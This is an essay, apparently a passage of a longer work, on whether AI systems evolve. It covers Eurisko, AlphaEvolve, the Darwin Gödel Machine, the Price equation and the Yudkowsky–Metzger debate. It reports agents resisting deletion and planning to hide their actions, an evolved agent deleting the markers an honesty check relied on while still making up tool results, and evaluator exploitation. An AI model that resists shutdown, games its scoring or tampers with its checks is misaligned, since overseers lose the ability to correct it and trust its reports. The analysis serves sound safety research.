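| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | 21% when the detector will monitor the agent | 7% when it will monitor another agent or a person |
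| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% when the memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% when it holds no such notes |
| Choose which services survive a cost cut | 51% when the agent would go | 64% when an ordinary tool would go |

In the first two pairs, agents acted against a change more often when it affected them. In the third, most of the resistance protected the clinic. The difference in the last pair could be due to chance, but agents were clearly willing to break the rule for an ordinary tool, so breaking it for themselves does not necessarily show a special attachment to their own survival. A study that counted only acts of self-protection would have attributed all four to the same motive.

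Zhang and colleagues consider other explanations. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a self-preservation rate of 61%, but in 43% of those cases it handed the decision back to the person. The researchers counted this as delay because the person had delegated the decision, although asking can be sensible. Some apparent resistance came from limited ability, such as ending a conversation too early. The models might also have been performing for a test. Two of the three models whose private reasoning the researchers could read called almost every episode a test, yet still showed self-preservation. Telling agents they were being evaluated lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%.

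The models' reasoning differed. The reasoning of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, mostly expressed concern for the users who depended on it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to its assigned goal and planned to hide what it was doing, which the researchers thought looked more like role-playing than self-protection. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reasoned mainly about its own survival in 35 of its 79 self-preserving episodes, but told the person so in only 17 of them. An agent's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of its motives.

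### Telling the three sources apart

Evolved, reasoned and imitated self-preservation can look the same while survival helps with the task. They should look different when it doesn't, such as when the task is finished or an equally good replacement with the same goals is ready to take over.

| Source | What the agent should do when survival does not serve the task | What should change the behaviour |
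|---|---|---|
| Evolved | Go on protecting itself, in ways that helped earlier versions to leave copies | Generations of different selection |
| Reasoned | Stop protecting itself and accept the replacement | A change in its goals or in what it expects to happen |
| Imitated | Go on protecting itself where a person or a fictional machine would | Different training text or a different role |

Zhang and colleagues came close to running this test. In their basic scenarios, the work would probably fail without the agent. Agents resisted and cited the task in 12% of episodes, and resisted and cited their own fate in 10%. When the researchers changed the story so that the work would go on without the agent, the cases citing the task fell by half, as expected if the agents were reasoning from the task, but the cases citing the agent's own fate didn't change. The latter fell to 3% only when the agent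 faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. Telling agents that a better successor was already available made no clear difference to how often they resisted and cited their own fate.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a role-swap test by Migliarini and colleagues that looks for the same bias when no task is under threat. A model judges a software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If it invents reasons against switching in the first role and dismisses equivalent reasons in the second, it is favouring whichever system it takes itself to be. An agent that cared only about getting the best software would give the same answer both times.

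Some of the self-preservation in current models probably doesn't come from reasoning about the assigned task, but it could still come from reasoning about another goal. An assistant that has learned to care about helping people might expect to help more of them if it survives, even after its current work is safe. To rule this out, researchers would have to offer a replacement that serves all the agent's goals equally well, which is difficult when nobody can list those goals.

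Of the other two sources, imitation is more likely than selection for now. Developers choose which models to copy, and a model that openly resists deletion gives them a reason to retrain it. Their choices would more naturally favour eagerness to please than fear of being switched off. That could change if the pressures on developers change, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that competition will produce selfish AI. Researchers could test more directly where self-preservation comes from by combining the two methods. They could train otherwise identical models on text with and without accounts of people and machines that fear their own end, then give both the knowledge test in which a high score leads to deletion. If only the model trained with those accounts failed on purpose, its self-preservation would have come from them.

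## Evolution as a way of building AI

Engineers can also apply selection on purpose, through directed evolution within one project or even one program. The outcome depends heavily on the score they choose, as Lenat discovered with Eurisko more than forty years ago.

### Eurisko and its scores

Eurisko searched for new ideas in fields such as number theory, chip design and a war game about fleets of ships. It gave every concept and rule of thumb a "Worth" of up to 1,000, which it adjusted with experience. In the war game, for example, the energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*.

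Lenat recalls in *EURISKO*, his 1983 paper on the program, that one of the first rules Eurisko invented, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. The researchers were excited but couldn't see what made it so good. They watched it closely and found that whenever a new conjecture earned a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Ordinary safeguards wouldn't have helped, because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards. Lenat therefore put a small part of the code, which he called the "meta-level", beyond the rules' reach.

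Another rule was that all machine-invented rules were terrible and Eurisko should delete them. Luckily, this rule was one of the first Eurisko deleted.

H59 happened to claim credit, and Eurisko's scoring rewarded it for that, although nobody had given it the goal of getting credit. Yudkowsky called the general problem, in which a self-modifying system ruins or exploits its own goals, "literally the oldest problem in Friendly AI". He thought sealed code would probably work for any AI in its early stages, but not for one that eventually has to improve its own goal system. He proposed that programmers instead tell a young AI that such changes are probably very undesirable, so that it avoids them until it can predict their effects in detail. For example, an AI could raise its estimate that a subgoal will work from 90% to 100%, which would make it spend more effort on that subgoal. An AI that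 can foresee the harm to its other goals has no reason to do this, but H59 could not foresee such effects.

Eurisko also gave Lenat some early evidence on whether mutations need to be guided by intelligence. In one experiment, simulated animals competed and the fittest produced mutated offspring. When the mutations were random, the animals hardly improved. Eurisko then identified which changes tended to occur together in successful animals, and made those combinations more likely. Soon a single generation could produce an animal with thicker, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears, and the population improved quickly. Lenat saw something similar in computer code. A random change to a large program usually broke it, but Eurisko could often make a useful change to a small piece if it had information about that piece's purpose.

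### How much thought to give each attempt

Yudkowsky described natural evolution as a process of design and testing in which the designer's intelligence is zero. Mutations are random, and selection doesn't favor a change that will only be useful later. Selection also acts on whole organisms, so evolution can't test ten livers in one body and keep the best. The huge number of attempts makes up for some of this. Yudkowsky accepted that a few million or billion blind mutations sometimes beat the best efforts of human programmers, but he thought people would win easily if they had the patience to make a billion attempts themselves.

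A fast AI could choose how much to think about each change. Suppose it has 1,000 units of computation and needs 10 of them to test a change. Yudkowsky's options use the budget as follows:

| Attempts | Thought per attempt | Total thought | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 990 | 10 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The best option depends on how much the chance of success rises with extra thought. Suppose a single attempt with 990 units of thought has a 50% chance of finding an improvement. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts do better when each has more than about a 6.7% chance. Fifty attempts need about 1.4% each, and a hundred blind mutations need about 0.7% each. A random change to a short sorting routine might succeed that often, but Lenat's experience suggests that a random change to a large program would not. Assuming independence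 also favors multiple attempts, since ten attempts by the same mind may all contain the same mistake.

The resources needed for testing also matter. If each test took 500 units, the AI could test only two blind mutations, or one change that it had used 500 units to think through. Testing a whole AI takes far more resources than testing one small function, so Yudkowsky argued that the larger the thing being changed, the more thought should go into each change.

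He therefore called directed evolution a tool of "infant AIs", which can do little except try many near-blind changes. He found it hard to imagine a mature AI using it on anything bigger than quicksort, a standard sorting routine only a few lines long.

### The chess tournament

Yudkowsky also asked what directed evolution would do to an AI's goals. Suppose someone makes many copies of an AI, mutates them at random and keeps the ones that play chess best. The winners would not necessarily evolve an instinct to survive or a desire to reproduce, even though evolution gave these to animals.

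Yudkowsky argued that AIs evolved through chess tournaments would develop neither an instinct to protect their own memory nor a desire to reproduce. They would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns, because their opponents attack pawns, but nothing in the tournament threatens their memory except losing. A desire to reproduce would be useless because an AI that wants to win so that it can reproduce plays no better than one that just wants to win, and its goal is more complicated. After enough rounds, whatever goals the first AI had would shrink to "Win at chess."

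The winners would also lose ways of thinking that are useful for many purposes, and develop ones that are useful only for chess. If the first AI cared about people, its descendants would probably stop caring, because caring gives no advantage in the tournament. Selection preserves a trait only if the test rewards that trait or another that comes with it.

The example assumes a tournament in which players can affect their survival only by winning. If a player could win by corrupting its opponent's memory, players that guarded their memory would leave more copies. The winners might also resist being switched off because, as Omohundro argued about his chess robot, they can't play chess while they are off. They would need to know about the off switch and be able to plan around it, but they wouldn't need an evolved fear of death.

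### Directed evolution and self-enhancement

An AI that redesigns itself can preserve a trait that no test rewards. It needs an accurate picture of itself that includes the trait, to predict which changes would damage the trait. It also has to know what the trait is for, or it might keep the trait in a form that no longer serves its purpose. In directed evolution, by contrast, the people running the tournament have to test for the trait in many different situations. Yudkowsky doubted that any set of tests could cover as many situations as the real world does.

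He had no plans to use evolution, but thought that someone else might. His conditions for a less dangerous tournament were:

- Start with an AI that has full causal validity semantics, his design for an AI that examines where its goals came from.
- Evolve components separately, and protect the goal system.
- Include tests that tell more Friendly AIs from less Friendly ones.
- Try to evolve Friendliness itself, not human instincts such as returning favours.
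- Let survival and reproduction depend only on performance at set tasks, so that the AIs don't have to fight for their lives.
- Screen mutations for harm as early as possible, a job that a community of AIs could share.

Yudkowsky thought a project that did all this, and took full responsibility for the result, "would probably work out okay". But the first condition is very demanding. A team that could meet it would already have an AI that could safely improve itself, and would have little need for a tournament.

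He concluded that "Evolution is Not Safe". He could think of no way to make undirected evolution acceptably safe, and he thought directed evolution was substantially less safe than self-modification. Evolution worried him because people can use it to turn computing power into intelligence without understanding what they are building. It was also popular among academics, so evolutionary projects might get ten times the money and hardware of their nearest rivals.

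### AlphaEvolve

Some recent systems use language models to make the mutations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe one that they built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a simple working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and gives it a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It picks some earlier programs from a database.
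2. It shows them and their scores to a language model, and asks for an improvement.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It adds promising programs to the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the highest scorers.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Another of its discoveries sped up an important step in training Google's Gemini models by 23% and cut their total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its mutations, so they helped speed up their own training.

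AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of attempts, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. AlphaEvolve also does better with more capable models, whereas FunSearch used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. AlphaEvolve can spend about 100 hours of computing time testing a single program, which would be impractical if most of the changes were random.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see what they contributed. On the same computing budget, results were clearly worse when the language model always started from the original program instead of building on earlier successes. Results were also worse when only a small model proposed the mutations.

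Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, came closer to Yudkowsky's budget question by comparing an expensive model with one that cost a fifteenth to a thirtieth as much for the same amount of text. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many attempts, but it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Sometimes a mixture of models did better than expensive models alone, perhaps because the weaker model suggested different approaches. Many cheap attempts can therefore be the better choice on an easy problem, but a hard one may need more thought per attempt. Neither study tested Yudkowsky's first option, a single attempt that uses almost the whole budget.

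AlphaEvolve also exploited faults in its evaluators, which Georgiev and colleagues called a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if an evaluator checks that a function is positive only at certain points, a program can score well with a function that is negative between them. Writing a good evaluator can take a long time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

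### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve mostly evolves programs for particular tasks, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves AI agents that rewrite their own code. It is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

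The system starts with one simple coding agent, a language model plus code that gives the model tools and instructions. The model stays fixed, and the agent can change only the code. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

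After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit part of a file without rewriting all of it, and to try a task several times and choose the best result. These changes also helped when the agent ran on other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%.

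Zhang and colleagues compared this with two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed, which suggests that the improved agents were also better at improving agents. In the other, the system always built on the latest agent, and one bad change held back all later agents. The full version could return to older agents or continue from a poor one. The best SWE-bench agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

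The Darwin Gödel Machine combines directed evolution with self-enhancement, because an agent works out how to improve itself but its test score determines how often it reproduces. It therefore has the weakness that Yudkowsky saw in tournaments, as another experiment showed. The language model sometimes falsely claimed that it had run a tool, and made up the results. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code attach markers to the record of every real tool use. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool use that had not happened. They then ran the system for 150 rounds with a score based mainly on this check.

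One agent made up tool results less often and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes in its line of descent, but it still made up tool results. Despite instructions to leave them alone, it had removed the markers that the check relied on. The researchers had hidden the checking code because agents cheated more often when they could see it, but the agents could still edit the code that contained the markers. Lenat had avoided this kind of weakness by putting his safeguard in code that Eurisko's rules could not change.

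### The forecast after 2025

Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong about the size of the programs. AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines of code at a time, far more than a quicksort needs. The method has also spread. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. Google Cloud has also offered AlphaEvolve to its customers.

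His reasoning has held up better than the forecast. He expected that changing large programs would take a lot of intelligence, and the new systems get that intelligence from language models, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes as "intelligent mutation operators". Yudkowsky considered intelligent mutations in 2001, but expected an AI capable of making them to do better by putting all its resources into improving itself directly. So far, language models have benefited from combining careful changes with selection among many attempts.

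One could defend the forecast by counting today's models as "infant AIs", since they can't redesign their own weights by understanding them. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test until an AI can do this.

These systems only partly test his warning about safety, because their users choose the score and can stop the search, and the language models' weights don't change. Since the weights are fixed, selection can't remove any concern for people that a model learned in training, though it might remove such concern in the chess tournament. New code around the model could still change how it behaves. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding safety to the score, which resembles Yudkowsky's condition that a tournament should test for Friendliness. But the agent that removed the markers got a perfect score on a test meant to reduce false statements.

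In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not alter the archive or the way the system chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a later system, Hyperagents (2026), that also lets agents edit the procedure that produces their modifications. Another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search with a measure based on clades, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). In biology, a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants. Under this measure, an agent can rank highly because its descendants do well, even if its own score is modest.

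## How much selection is needed before anything evolves

The programs in AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine evolve because engineers arranged the copying, the tests and the score. Perry Metzger expected evolution to continue among future machines whether or not anyone arranged it. He wrote on a mailing list about superintelligence that getting rid of it would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation". In *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, Metzger (2004) argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their traits.

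Yudkowsky disagreed at the time, and returned to the claim three years later in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He complained that Metzger predicted some selection pressure without estimating how much. The pressure could be too weak to matter, just as the gravity between two people in a room is far too weak to move either of them.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that measures how much of a change in a population comes from selection. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, explains it with types that each make up some share of a population. Let pᵢ be the share of type i and zᵢ its value for some trait, such as height. The average for the whole population is the sum over all types:

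z̄ = Σ pᵢzᵢ

In the next generation, the descendants of type i have a share pᵢ′ and an average trait value zᵢ′. They count towards their parents' type even if they differ from it, so the 170 cm child of a 160 cm parent belongs with the 160 cm group. The average has therefore changed by:

Δz̄ = Σ pᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ pᵢzᵢ

To separate the causes, we add and subtract Σ pᵢ′zᵢ, which is what the new average would have been if all descendants had been exactly like their parents:

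Δz̄ = (Σ pᵢ′zᵢ − Σ pᵢzᵢ) + (Σ pᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σ pᵢ′zᵢ)

In the first bracket, the selection term, only the shares change, because some types leave more descendants than others. The second bracket is the transmission term, which includes everything other than selection. Only the trait values change there, because descendants differ from their parents.

Relative fitness, wᵢ, is the new share divided by the old one, pᵢ′/pᵢ. Its average over the population is 1. Putting it into the equation gives the usual form:

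Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + Σ pᵢwᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Here "cov" is covariance, which is large only if fitness and the trait both vary a lot and vary together.

In Mann's example, a grocer has three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, for an average of 0.5. A shopper takes the best one, so the average in the basket is 0.9, and selection accounts for the whole rise of 0.4. If the shopper first squeezes every apple, lowering the quality of each by 0.05, the basket's average is 0.85. Selection still contributes +0.4, and transmission contributes −0.05.

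Yudkowsky used a shorter version of the equation with only the covariance, and noted that it needs a correction when something besides inheritance changes the trait. He also pointed out that the equation uses relative fitness. If a "Frodo gene" makes its bearer save the whole species from extinction, the gene doesn't become more common, because those without it benefit just as much.

### A hundred programs

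Suppose 100 programs compete for computing time. Ten have a trait that gives them a fitness of 1.5, while the other 90 have a fitness of 1. The 10 leave 15 copies and the 90 leave 90. If every copy matches its parent, 15 programs out of 105 now have the trait, so its share has risen from 10% to 14.3%.

Now suppose that only half of the copies inherit the trait, perhaps because each one goes through some retraining. The 10 programs still leave 15 copies, but on average only 7.5 have the trait. Its share falls to 7.1%, so the trait is disappearing even though it is as useful as before.

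Developers can also spread a trait by adding it to other programs. If all 15 copies inherit the trait and developers add it to a fifth of the other 90 programs, 18 more programs have it and its share rises to 31.4%.

| What happens in copying | New share | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copies inherit the trait | 14.3% | +4.3 points | 0 |
| Half of the copies inherit it | 7.1% | +4.3 points | −7.1 points |
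| All inherit it, and developers add it to a fifth of the other copies | 31.4% | +4.3 points | +17.1 points |

Someone who saw only the jump to 31.4% might credit natural selection with all of it, although the developers' additions account for four-fifths.

Heredity matters even more over several generations. With perfect copying, the trait's share passes 90% in the eleventh generation. If 80% of copies inherit the trait, its share rises towards 40% and levels off, because the losses in copying then cancel the advantage. If half inherit it, its share is below 4% after three generations.

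The size of the advantage matters too. If the trait gave a fitness of 1.0001 instead of 1.5, it would still predict perfectly which programs leave more copies, but one generation of perfect copying would raise its share by only 0.0009 percentage points. Yudkowsky warned against confusing correlation with covariance because two things can be strongly correlated even if one of them barely varies.

An experiment reported by Caltech found something similar in digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. The researchers paired types that had evolved under low mutation rates with types that had evolved under high ones. In 12 of 40 pairs, the low-rate type copied itself 1.5 times as fast. They then had these 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. In every pair, the slower type won once the rate was high enough, and the researchers believe this was because mutations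 did it less harm. So a type that copies itself 50% faster can still lose to one that passes on its traits more reliably.

### Seven conditions

Yudkowsky listed seven conditions that together would let evolution produce complex adaptations by itself:

1. There are entities that replicate.
2. They differ substantially in their characteristics.
3. They differ substantially in how much they reproduce.
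4. The characteristics stay correlated with reproduction.
5. Descendants inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations.
6. New individuals often make up a significant part of the breeding population.
7. All of this continues through many rounds.

The second, third and fourth conditions make the selection term large. Accurate inheritance keeps the transmission term from cancelling it, and frequent births over many rounds let small changes add up. The LessWrong wiki's summary of the essay also lists continuing sources of new variation as a condition, because once every program has the useful trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't change the trait any further.

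Yudkowsky took his figures from biology. A mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population at all. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, another of his 2007 essays, gives a formula for how long this takes when it does happen:

Generations = 2 ln(N) / s

A mutation with reproductive advantage s takes an average of 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through a population of size N. With a 3% advantage, that is 768 generations in a population of 100,000 and 875 in a population of 500,000. A complex adaptation takes much longer, because a gene that depends on another gene gives little benefit until the other is common.

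Genes can last many generations because cells copy DNA with only about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene of 1,000 bases has a better than 99% chance of surviving 768 generations unchanged. By contrast, a trait that each parent passes on with 90% probability has a 66% chance of lasting four generations and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty.

Metzger had already seen an earlier version of the list in 2004 and answered it point by point. He said that even slight advantages lead to large changes in the long run, like compound interest. The formula supports him, but the changes can take a long time, depending on the length of a generation. If a new generation of AI models appears every year, 768 generations will take more than seven centuries, whereas a program that copies itself every hour will go through them in 32 days.

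He also doubted that selection needs many generations, citing Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals that had produced astounding changes within about a dozen. But breeders who let only the tamest animals reproduce give tameness an advantage far larger than 3%, and they mostly sort variation that the animals already have. In a few hundred generations, researchers have bred simple neural networks that steer robots home or help them escape predators, again by choosing the parents deliberately. Strong selection worked fast in these cases, but they don't show how strong selection would be if nobody were choosing.

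Yudkowsky had earlier listed frequent death as a requirement, because it frees up resources. Metzger objected that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve. That is true, but microbes die in enormous numbers from hunger and other causes. The argument depends on turnover, and a population can have a lot of turnover even if its members don't age.

Metzger's most interesting reply was that heredity would matter less in future, because entities would design their descendants instead of relying on blind mutation. In the Price equation, deliberate redesign goes into the transmission term. Metzger may be right that future machines will change a great deal, but if their designers make most of the changes, those changes are not evidence of natural selection. He did expect selection to continue alongside design, which is consistent with the equation.

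### Corporations

Metzger thought that companies evolve. Yudkowsky agreed that they compete for limited resources, sometimes produce spin-offs and sometimes die, which satisfies Metzger's conditions. But a company's character depends heavily on a few senior people, who can't be copied into a spin-off. If a company's descendants hardly resemble it after about four generations, selection can't accumulate for longer than that, because the effects of earlier selection have been lost. Even if companies copied themselves as exactly as DNA does, they would have had at most ten generations so far.

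Bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, so the ones we see are more competent than average, but surviving once doesn't create new traits. Yudkowsky compared this to stars. The stars we see tend to be long-lived because many short-lived ones have already exploded, but they don't pass their longevity on to later stars.

He also compared the amounts of information involved. If one company in eight survives, selection has supplied three bits, since halving eight three times leaves one. A feature that takes 100 bits to specify is one of about 10³⁰ possibilities, far too many to search through with a few bankruptcies. Company features that need hundreds of bits must therefore come mostly from the people who design them, and bankruptcy adds a few bits afterward.

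### Nanodevices and grey goo

Molecular machines that build copies of themselves could satisfy the heredity condition much better than companies, since they could copy their instructions exactly for thousands of generations. Yudkowsky thought they might still not evolve, because they would hardly vary. The Foresight Institute had suggested encrypting their instructions so that a change to a single bit would scramble everything, and a device with such an error couldn't build working offspring. If a device was assembled slightly wrong, its offspring would still get a copy of the original instructions.

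A few assembly errors might copy themselves without changing the instructions. Yudkowsky called these prions, after misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. For example, a robot arm might fail to pick up one carbon atom and so build another arm with the same fault. Suppose the fault speeds up copying, so that the device copies itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. By the formula above, an advantage that small would take more than two billion generations, or over 70,000 years, to spread through 100,000 devices.

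*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends simplicity as another protection. In living things, a mutation that acts early in development can change the whole body, while one that acts later may only adjust a detail, so evolution has a wide range of variations to act on. Nanomachines that are only meant to replicate safely should therefore have a simpler and less capable design.

"Grey goo" means runaway nanodevices that turn everything around them into more of themselves. Yudkowsky expected them to run out of material after a few generations. If each device contained a billion atoms, a single device would use up the Earth in fewer than 140 doublings. Over 140 generations, a 3% advantage multiplies a variant's odds by about 60, so a variant that started as one device in a million would still be rarer than one in 10,000.

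Once grey goo had eaten the Earth, evolution would almost stop. The diamond devices would be very stable and would need to rebuild some of their number only after an asteroid strike. Yudkowsky measured generations by how much of the population is new, so replacing 1% of the devices counts as a hundredth of a generation. He estimated that less than one generation might pass before the Sun died. This frightened him more than anything else about grey goo, because nothing interesting would ever happen again.

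### One broken brake

In the grey goo scenario, the goo kills everyone without evolving, so a lack of complex adaptations is little reassurance. In a comment under the essay, Bostrom accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that selection could have important results without producing such structures.

Bostrom imagined nanobots that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A mutation leaves one nanobot's offspring without a working circuit, so they go on copying after all the others have stopped. If there are a trillion ordinary nanobots and one mutant whose line doubles every 1,000 seconds, the mutants will outnumber the rest in about 11 hours. The mutation only broke the circuit, and one step of selection was enough. Bostrom added that the economist Robin Hanson's imagined space colonists, who burn up resources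 as they spread, could dominate the frontier in a similar way even if they were very rare at first.

This is the strongest reply to the essay. Breaking a part is much easier than building one, since most random changes to a working mechanism damage it. The mutant's advantage can also be enormous, because its competitors have stopped reproducing. Most of the seven conditions hardly matter then. The mutants must still pass on the fault, but only for a few dozen generations.

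People who discussed nanotechnology online already knew of the danger. Ian (1992), in *Evolution and nanotech*, described a machine that sits in a tank of liquid plastic, makes telephones and occasionally replaces worn-out copies of itself. A mutation like the ones that cause cancer could make it reproduce constantly and never make a telephone, and its offspring would soon fill the tank. The owner could throw the tank into a furnace, but that wouldn't work for machines inside a patient or loose in the environment. The newsgroup's moderator replied that people know enough about evolution to build either machines that evolve or machines that don't, and that building the kind that evolve would be "considered antisocial".

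Encryption answers part of Bostrom's objection. If the instructions for the stopping circuit are encrypted along with everything else, a random change to them won't produce a nanobot that works but can't stop. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked whether a simple checksum, a short calculation that detects errors, would be enough. Another pointed out that a mutation could break the checking step and leave a machine that still worked. With encryption, breaking the decryption step leaves a machine that can't read its instructions.

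But someone has to choose to use encryption. A different commenter expected makers to avoid it in the end, because constant decryption uses a lot of resources and an encrypted device can't adapt to new threats. Encryption also doesn't always prevent change. Some computer viruses are encrypted to hide them from antivirus software, but are designed to alter themselves after decryption. Encryption also protects only against accidents. A person who has the key can remove the brake on purpose, without any mutation.

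### What gets copied

Several commenters thought Yudkowsky was wrong to focus on whether a company resembles its parent company. Even when it doesn't, companies pass on business methods, documents, employees and computer programs, often in digital form. One commenter cited Eric Beinhocker's book *The Origin of Wealth*, which treats business plans, broadly defined, as the unit of selection. A successful plan can spread to many companies even if none of them starts a new company.

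This correction is reasonable, but it doesn't show that heredity is accurate. Another commenter answered that people understand the same business model in different ways, so they probably copy it loosely. Useful methods can also spread slowly. W. Edwards Deming and others promoted statistical quality control to American manufacturers from the 1930s to the mid-1980s, but a commenter who knew the field said few companies adopted it.

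Software is a better candidate, because a computer can copy a program without error. One commenter worried more about the software of nanodevices than about the devices themselves, since software could copy itself quickly and accurately for many generations. The same applies to AI, but the answer again depends on what is copied. If a company runs a million copies of a trained network, the files are identical, so the selection term is zero within that group. A new model it trains may inherit some of the old model's data, code and habits, but usually not exactly. People also fine-tune existing networks and share the results, an intermediate case that keeps most of the original and adds some variation. Anyone arguing about selection on AI has to specify which kind of copying they mean, because the kinds differ in reliability and number of generations.

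### Building abilities and sorting types

Yudkowsky's conditions are demanding because he was asking when selection can build something new. An eye or a wing needs many changes that each depend on earlier ones, and blind mutation supplies them one at a time. Making an existing type more common requires much less. In the example of the hundred programs, the trait could go from 10% to over 90% in 11 generations without changing.

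Metzger's conditions are closer to what sorting requires, but he left out that heredity must be strong enough to survive copying and that the advantage must be large enough to matter in the time available. His comparison with gravity is still a poor fit, because people can weaken selection by reducing variation or controlling what gets copied. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper about AI and natural selection, accordingly treats evolution as Darwinian to varying degrees.

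Selection on AI doesn't have to build the complex parts, because training can give a single model elaborate skills before anyone decides whether to copy it, much as people supply the complicated features of companies. If eight such models differ in character and customers keep only one, that choice provides three bits of selection, which is far too little to create a talent for flattery but enough to pick the model that already has it. A few more rounds could make flattery common across the industry, but they would be very unlikely to produce a complex new drive to survive and reproduce unless training had already produced one in some of the models.

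## Whether faithful copying or a single ruler would end selection

Selection can act on AIs only if they differ in something they pass on. It would stop if every AI had the same goals and copied them perfectly. It would also stop favouring the most ruthless AIs if a single authority decided which ones could spread.

AIs might ensure faithful copying themselves. An AI with goals has an instrumental reason to preserve them, so it will compare each copy with the original before running it and test any new model it builds for the same goals. If it succeeds, all its descendants will have the same goals, and selection among them can't favour one goal over another.

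Selection could still act between AIs that started with different goals, and accurate copying makes this selection stronger. Suppose one AI in a million cares only about spreading, and its line grows 10% faster per generation than the others. If every AI copies its goals perfectly, that line will make up half the population after about 145 generations. So faithful copying solves the problem only if all the AIs start with good goals, or if those that do can stop the rest.

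### A community that polices itself

In 2001 Yudkowsky described how a community of Friendly AIs might protect its goals even while it evolved. He thought evolving whole AIs was inefficient, but supposed for the sake of argument that it was the only way to surpass human intelligence. In his example, a mature Friendly AI gets a computer with a thousand new chips and makes a hundred copies of itself, each running on ten chips. The best twelve survive a round of tests. The offspring of their 78 possible matings (counting each AI with itself) and mutants of the best ten bring the number back to a hundred.

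Each AI competes only because it expects the tournament to produce AIs that serve Friendliness better, so all of them want to find and remove any mutation that damages Friendliness. Yudkowsky proposed two screenings, one using a tenth of the available computing capacity and the other using all of it. The smaller screening should be enough to catch every harmful change by itself. If the full screening ever catches something that the smaller one missed, the community treats this as a mock catastrophe and abandons the tournament as unsafe.

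He expected most harmful changes to be blatant, with fewer at each subtler level. For every change that got past both the smaller screening and the full one, a thousand might pass the smaller one and fail the full one. In that case, the chance of a real catastrophe before the first mock one is about 0.1%.

That figure holds only if the two screenings fail independently. The same AI runs both, with the same idea of what counts as harm, so they could easily miss the same harmful changes. Suppose the AI's idea of Friendliness doesn't cover a tenth of the changes that get past the smaller screening. More computing won't expose those changes, so the chance of a catastrophe without warning rises to 10%. If it covers none of them, there will never be a mock catastrophe, and the community will take that absence as proof of safety.

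Yudkowsky thought a community could also police itself if its members reproduced freely by buying their own computers. A deadly failure would have to pass the screening, change an AI's goals without the AI or the community detecting it, and help the AI reproduce. The community could also keep versions of the original AI to spot gradual change. He called a build-up of such failures "unlikely verging on the absurd", and pointed out that even humans, the products of unopposed evolution, include some genuine altruists.

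A random change would rarely meet all three conditions, but the community's safety also depends on how many changes it makes. If one change in a billion is deadly, a community that makes a thousand changes a year would average one deadly failure every million years, while one that makes a billion changes a day would average about one a day. The old versions are a good defence against drift, but they would share any blind spot the original AI had. The AIs also need to read their own goals, which today's trained networks can't reliably do.

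### Changes that don't come from copying

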